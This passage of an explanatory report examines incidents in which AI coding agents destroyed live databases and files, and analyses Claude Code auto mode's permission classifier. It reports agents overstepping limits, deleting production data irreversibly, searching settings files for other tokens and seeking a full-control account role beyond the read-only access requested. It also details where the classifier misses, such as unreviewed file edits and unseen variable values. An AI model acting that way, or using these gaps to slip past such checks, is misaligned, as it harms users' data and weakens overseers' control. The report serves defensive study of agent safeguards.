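Railway also delayed deletions only on its website, where customers had 48 hours to cancel them. Deletions through the API took effect at once. A week after the incident, Railway extended the delay to volume deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample time to cancel the deletion, although the service might still have been down until someone did.

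The new delay may not cover every deletion. In June, a customer accidentally deleted a live project from the command line and asked for help on Railway's forum. Someone, apparently from Railway's staff, replied in whoszsubham's *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026) that command-line and API deletions were still immediate and permanent. That contradicts the changelog, unless deleting a whole project is handled differently from deleting one volume. An operator who relies on a delay like this should first test it on data that doesn't matter.

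An independent backup is useful even when every other safeguard fails. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume, and gives the example of a nightly export at 03:00. With that schedule, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings even without Railway's help. The copy must also be out of the agent's reach, because an account-wide token could probably have deleted an export stored in the same Railway account.

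### Later cases

In late July 2026, a developer reported losing a personal website's database to an agent that had not decided to delete anything. The first-hand source is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) describes in detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes the loss as having "reportedly" occurred. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used a program called Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. This comparison needs a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent supplied the live database's address instead.

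Prisma reset all 22 tables. It rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared entirely. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article from Prisma itself, confirms that the program works this way. It empties the shadow database on every run without asking, and the documentation warns users not to enter the live database's address there. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison, so a rule that blocks commands with "delete" or "reset" in their names would have let it through. A delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have helped either, because the command erased the volume's contents and left the volume in place. A read-only login to the live database would have prevented the loss, even if the agent used the wrong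 address.

Madden argues that warnings are a poor defence against agents. When an older tool stops with a warning, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that option. Prisma 8 therefore has no shadow database and no reset command. The argument is sound, although Madden is promoting a new product, because an agent can't run a command that the tool doesn't have. Madden also admits that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's credentials and connects directly.

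An agent can also pick up live credentials without looking for them. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a company describes how its agent inherited them from a settings file. Without that file, the Prisma command the agent ran would have reached only a local database and done no damage.

In another case, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment for stock-options analysis software. It mistook junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git records so badly that the file history was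 unrecoverable, and Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. Running the agent under an account that couldn't write to the live folder would have stopped it from deleting the files there.

The deletion of the Swedish television season is also only alleged. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss to an agent with access to the production server. Without a first-hand account of the commands, credentials and backups, nobody can tell which safeguard was missing.

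Users of other companies' agents have made similar complaints. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, alleges that Google's Antigravity erased a live database while trying to reset an administrator's password. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex alleges that it deleted 700 gigabytes when asked to tidy one project folder. Neither post proves much by itself, but the problem probably isn't limited to one company's models.

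### Claude Code's automatic permission check

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with review by the classifier, the model mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of scrutiny.

1. Tools that only read, such as those that open a file or search text, run without review, as do actions that match narrow rules the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse them.
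3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict, and the tools' output because an attacker could hide instructions there. The classifier judges what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons through whatever the first flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user.

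In one of Anthropic's examples of a blocked action, an agent gets a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens, which closely resembles the PocketOS case. A similar check at PocketOS would probably have stopped the deletion request, since nobody had asked for a deletion. It might not have stopped the agent from finding the token, because an agent can open files with the built-in reader without review. The July command would have been harder to catch because, if the live address comes from a settings file, the command may contain only a variable name, and the classifier can't access the variable's value.

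Anthropic published these error rates.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, out of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the agent far less annoying to use but causes more misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%, a range that includes the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's later experiment.

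If an agent attempted one dangerous action in every 10,000 (an invented figure), a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. At these rates, the classifier would block 83 of them and miss 17. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, so only 2% of its blocks would be correct. This many wrong blocks is tolerable here because the agent usually has to retry only once after each, but it would be intolerable if each block took a server offline.

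The misses matter more, because one of them can delete a database. If the classifier misses each dangerous action independently with probability 0.17, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − 0.83ⁿ,

which is 53% after four dangerous attempts and 84% after ten. With an 11% miss rate, the chance reaches 50% after six. Retries add to the risk. An agent that tries three versions of the same dangerous action before Claude Code stops it has up to a 43% chance of getting one through, if the verdicts are independent. They probably aren't, since a classifier that blocks one version is likely to block the next.

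The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the classifier missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios about running software services. The testers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so 81% is a poor guide to ordinary use. But many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. This gap could matter on a live system where saving a settings file automatically updates the service. Version control can restore the file, but the change will already have affected customers.

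Auto mode uses a classifier that can stop an agent from getting excessive permissions. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to get a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. This protection relies on one model's judgement of another model's action, whereas a token with narrower permissions limits what the agent can do regardless of what either model decides.

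### What incident reports can show

PocketOS shows in detail how a deletion can happen, but it says nothing about how often agents delete live data. The number of public reports is roughly

runs by agents × share of runs that do damage × share of damage that someone reports.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its summary doesn't explain how it selected the cases. Even a careful count wouldn't show how often agents do damage, because the total number of runs is unknown. If we guess that there were ten million runs and the 188 cases were all the damage done, the rate would be about one in 53,000. If people reported only 1% of the damage, it would be about one in 530.

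The cases that become public are also unusual. The PocketOS story involved a nine-second deletion, a confession and stranded customers, whereas a developer who quickly restores a lost table has little reason to write about it. A company may prefer to keep a serious loss quiet. Most of the cases above involve Claude models, which could mean that those models are more destructive, that more people use them for this work, or that journalists now look for incidents involving them.

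People who publish accounts of these incidents often have something at stake. Crane blamed two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, while Railway used its reply to promote its own tools for agents. Their conflicting interests make their agreement on the token and the request more persuasive. The July loss has no comparable account from a second party. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of it: the Reddit post and articles on two small websites, one of which dates the loss to August.

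Incident records can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, and Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether recovery was possible. Anyone who adds up such entries would count PocketOS as a permanent loss.

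One confirmed case is enough reason to remove account-wide tokens from developers' machines, because doing so is easy. For safeguards that take more work, such as having a person review every command, the operator needs to know how often such incidents happen and how much damage the reviews would prevent. Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, but only in sessions its safety systems had already flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage reviews would prevent.

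A random sample of all sessions would give a better estimate. Hosting companies could provide another estimate by counting how many deletions customers cancel during a 48-hour delay. They would need to count agents' requests separately from people's, for instance by issuing agents their own tokens. In April, Railway's API treated the agent's request just like one from an ordinary script.
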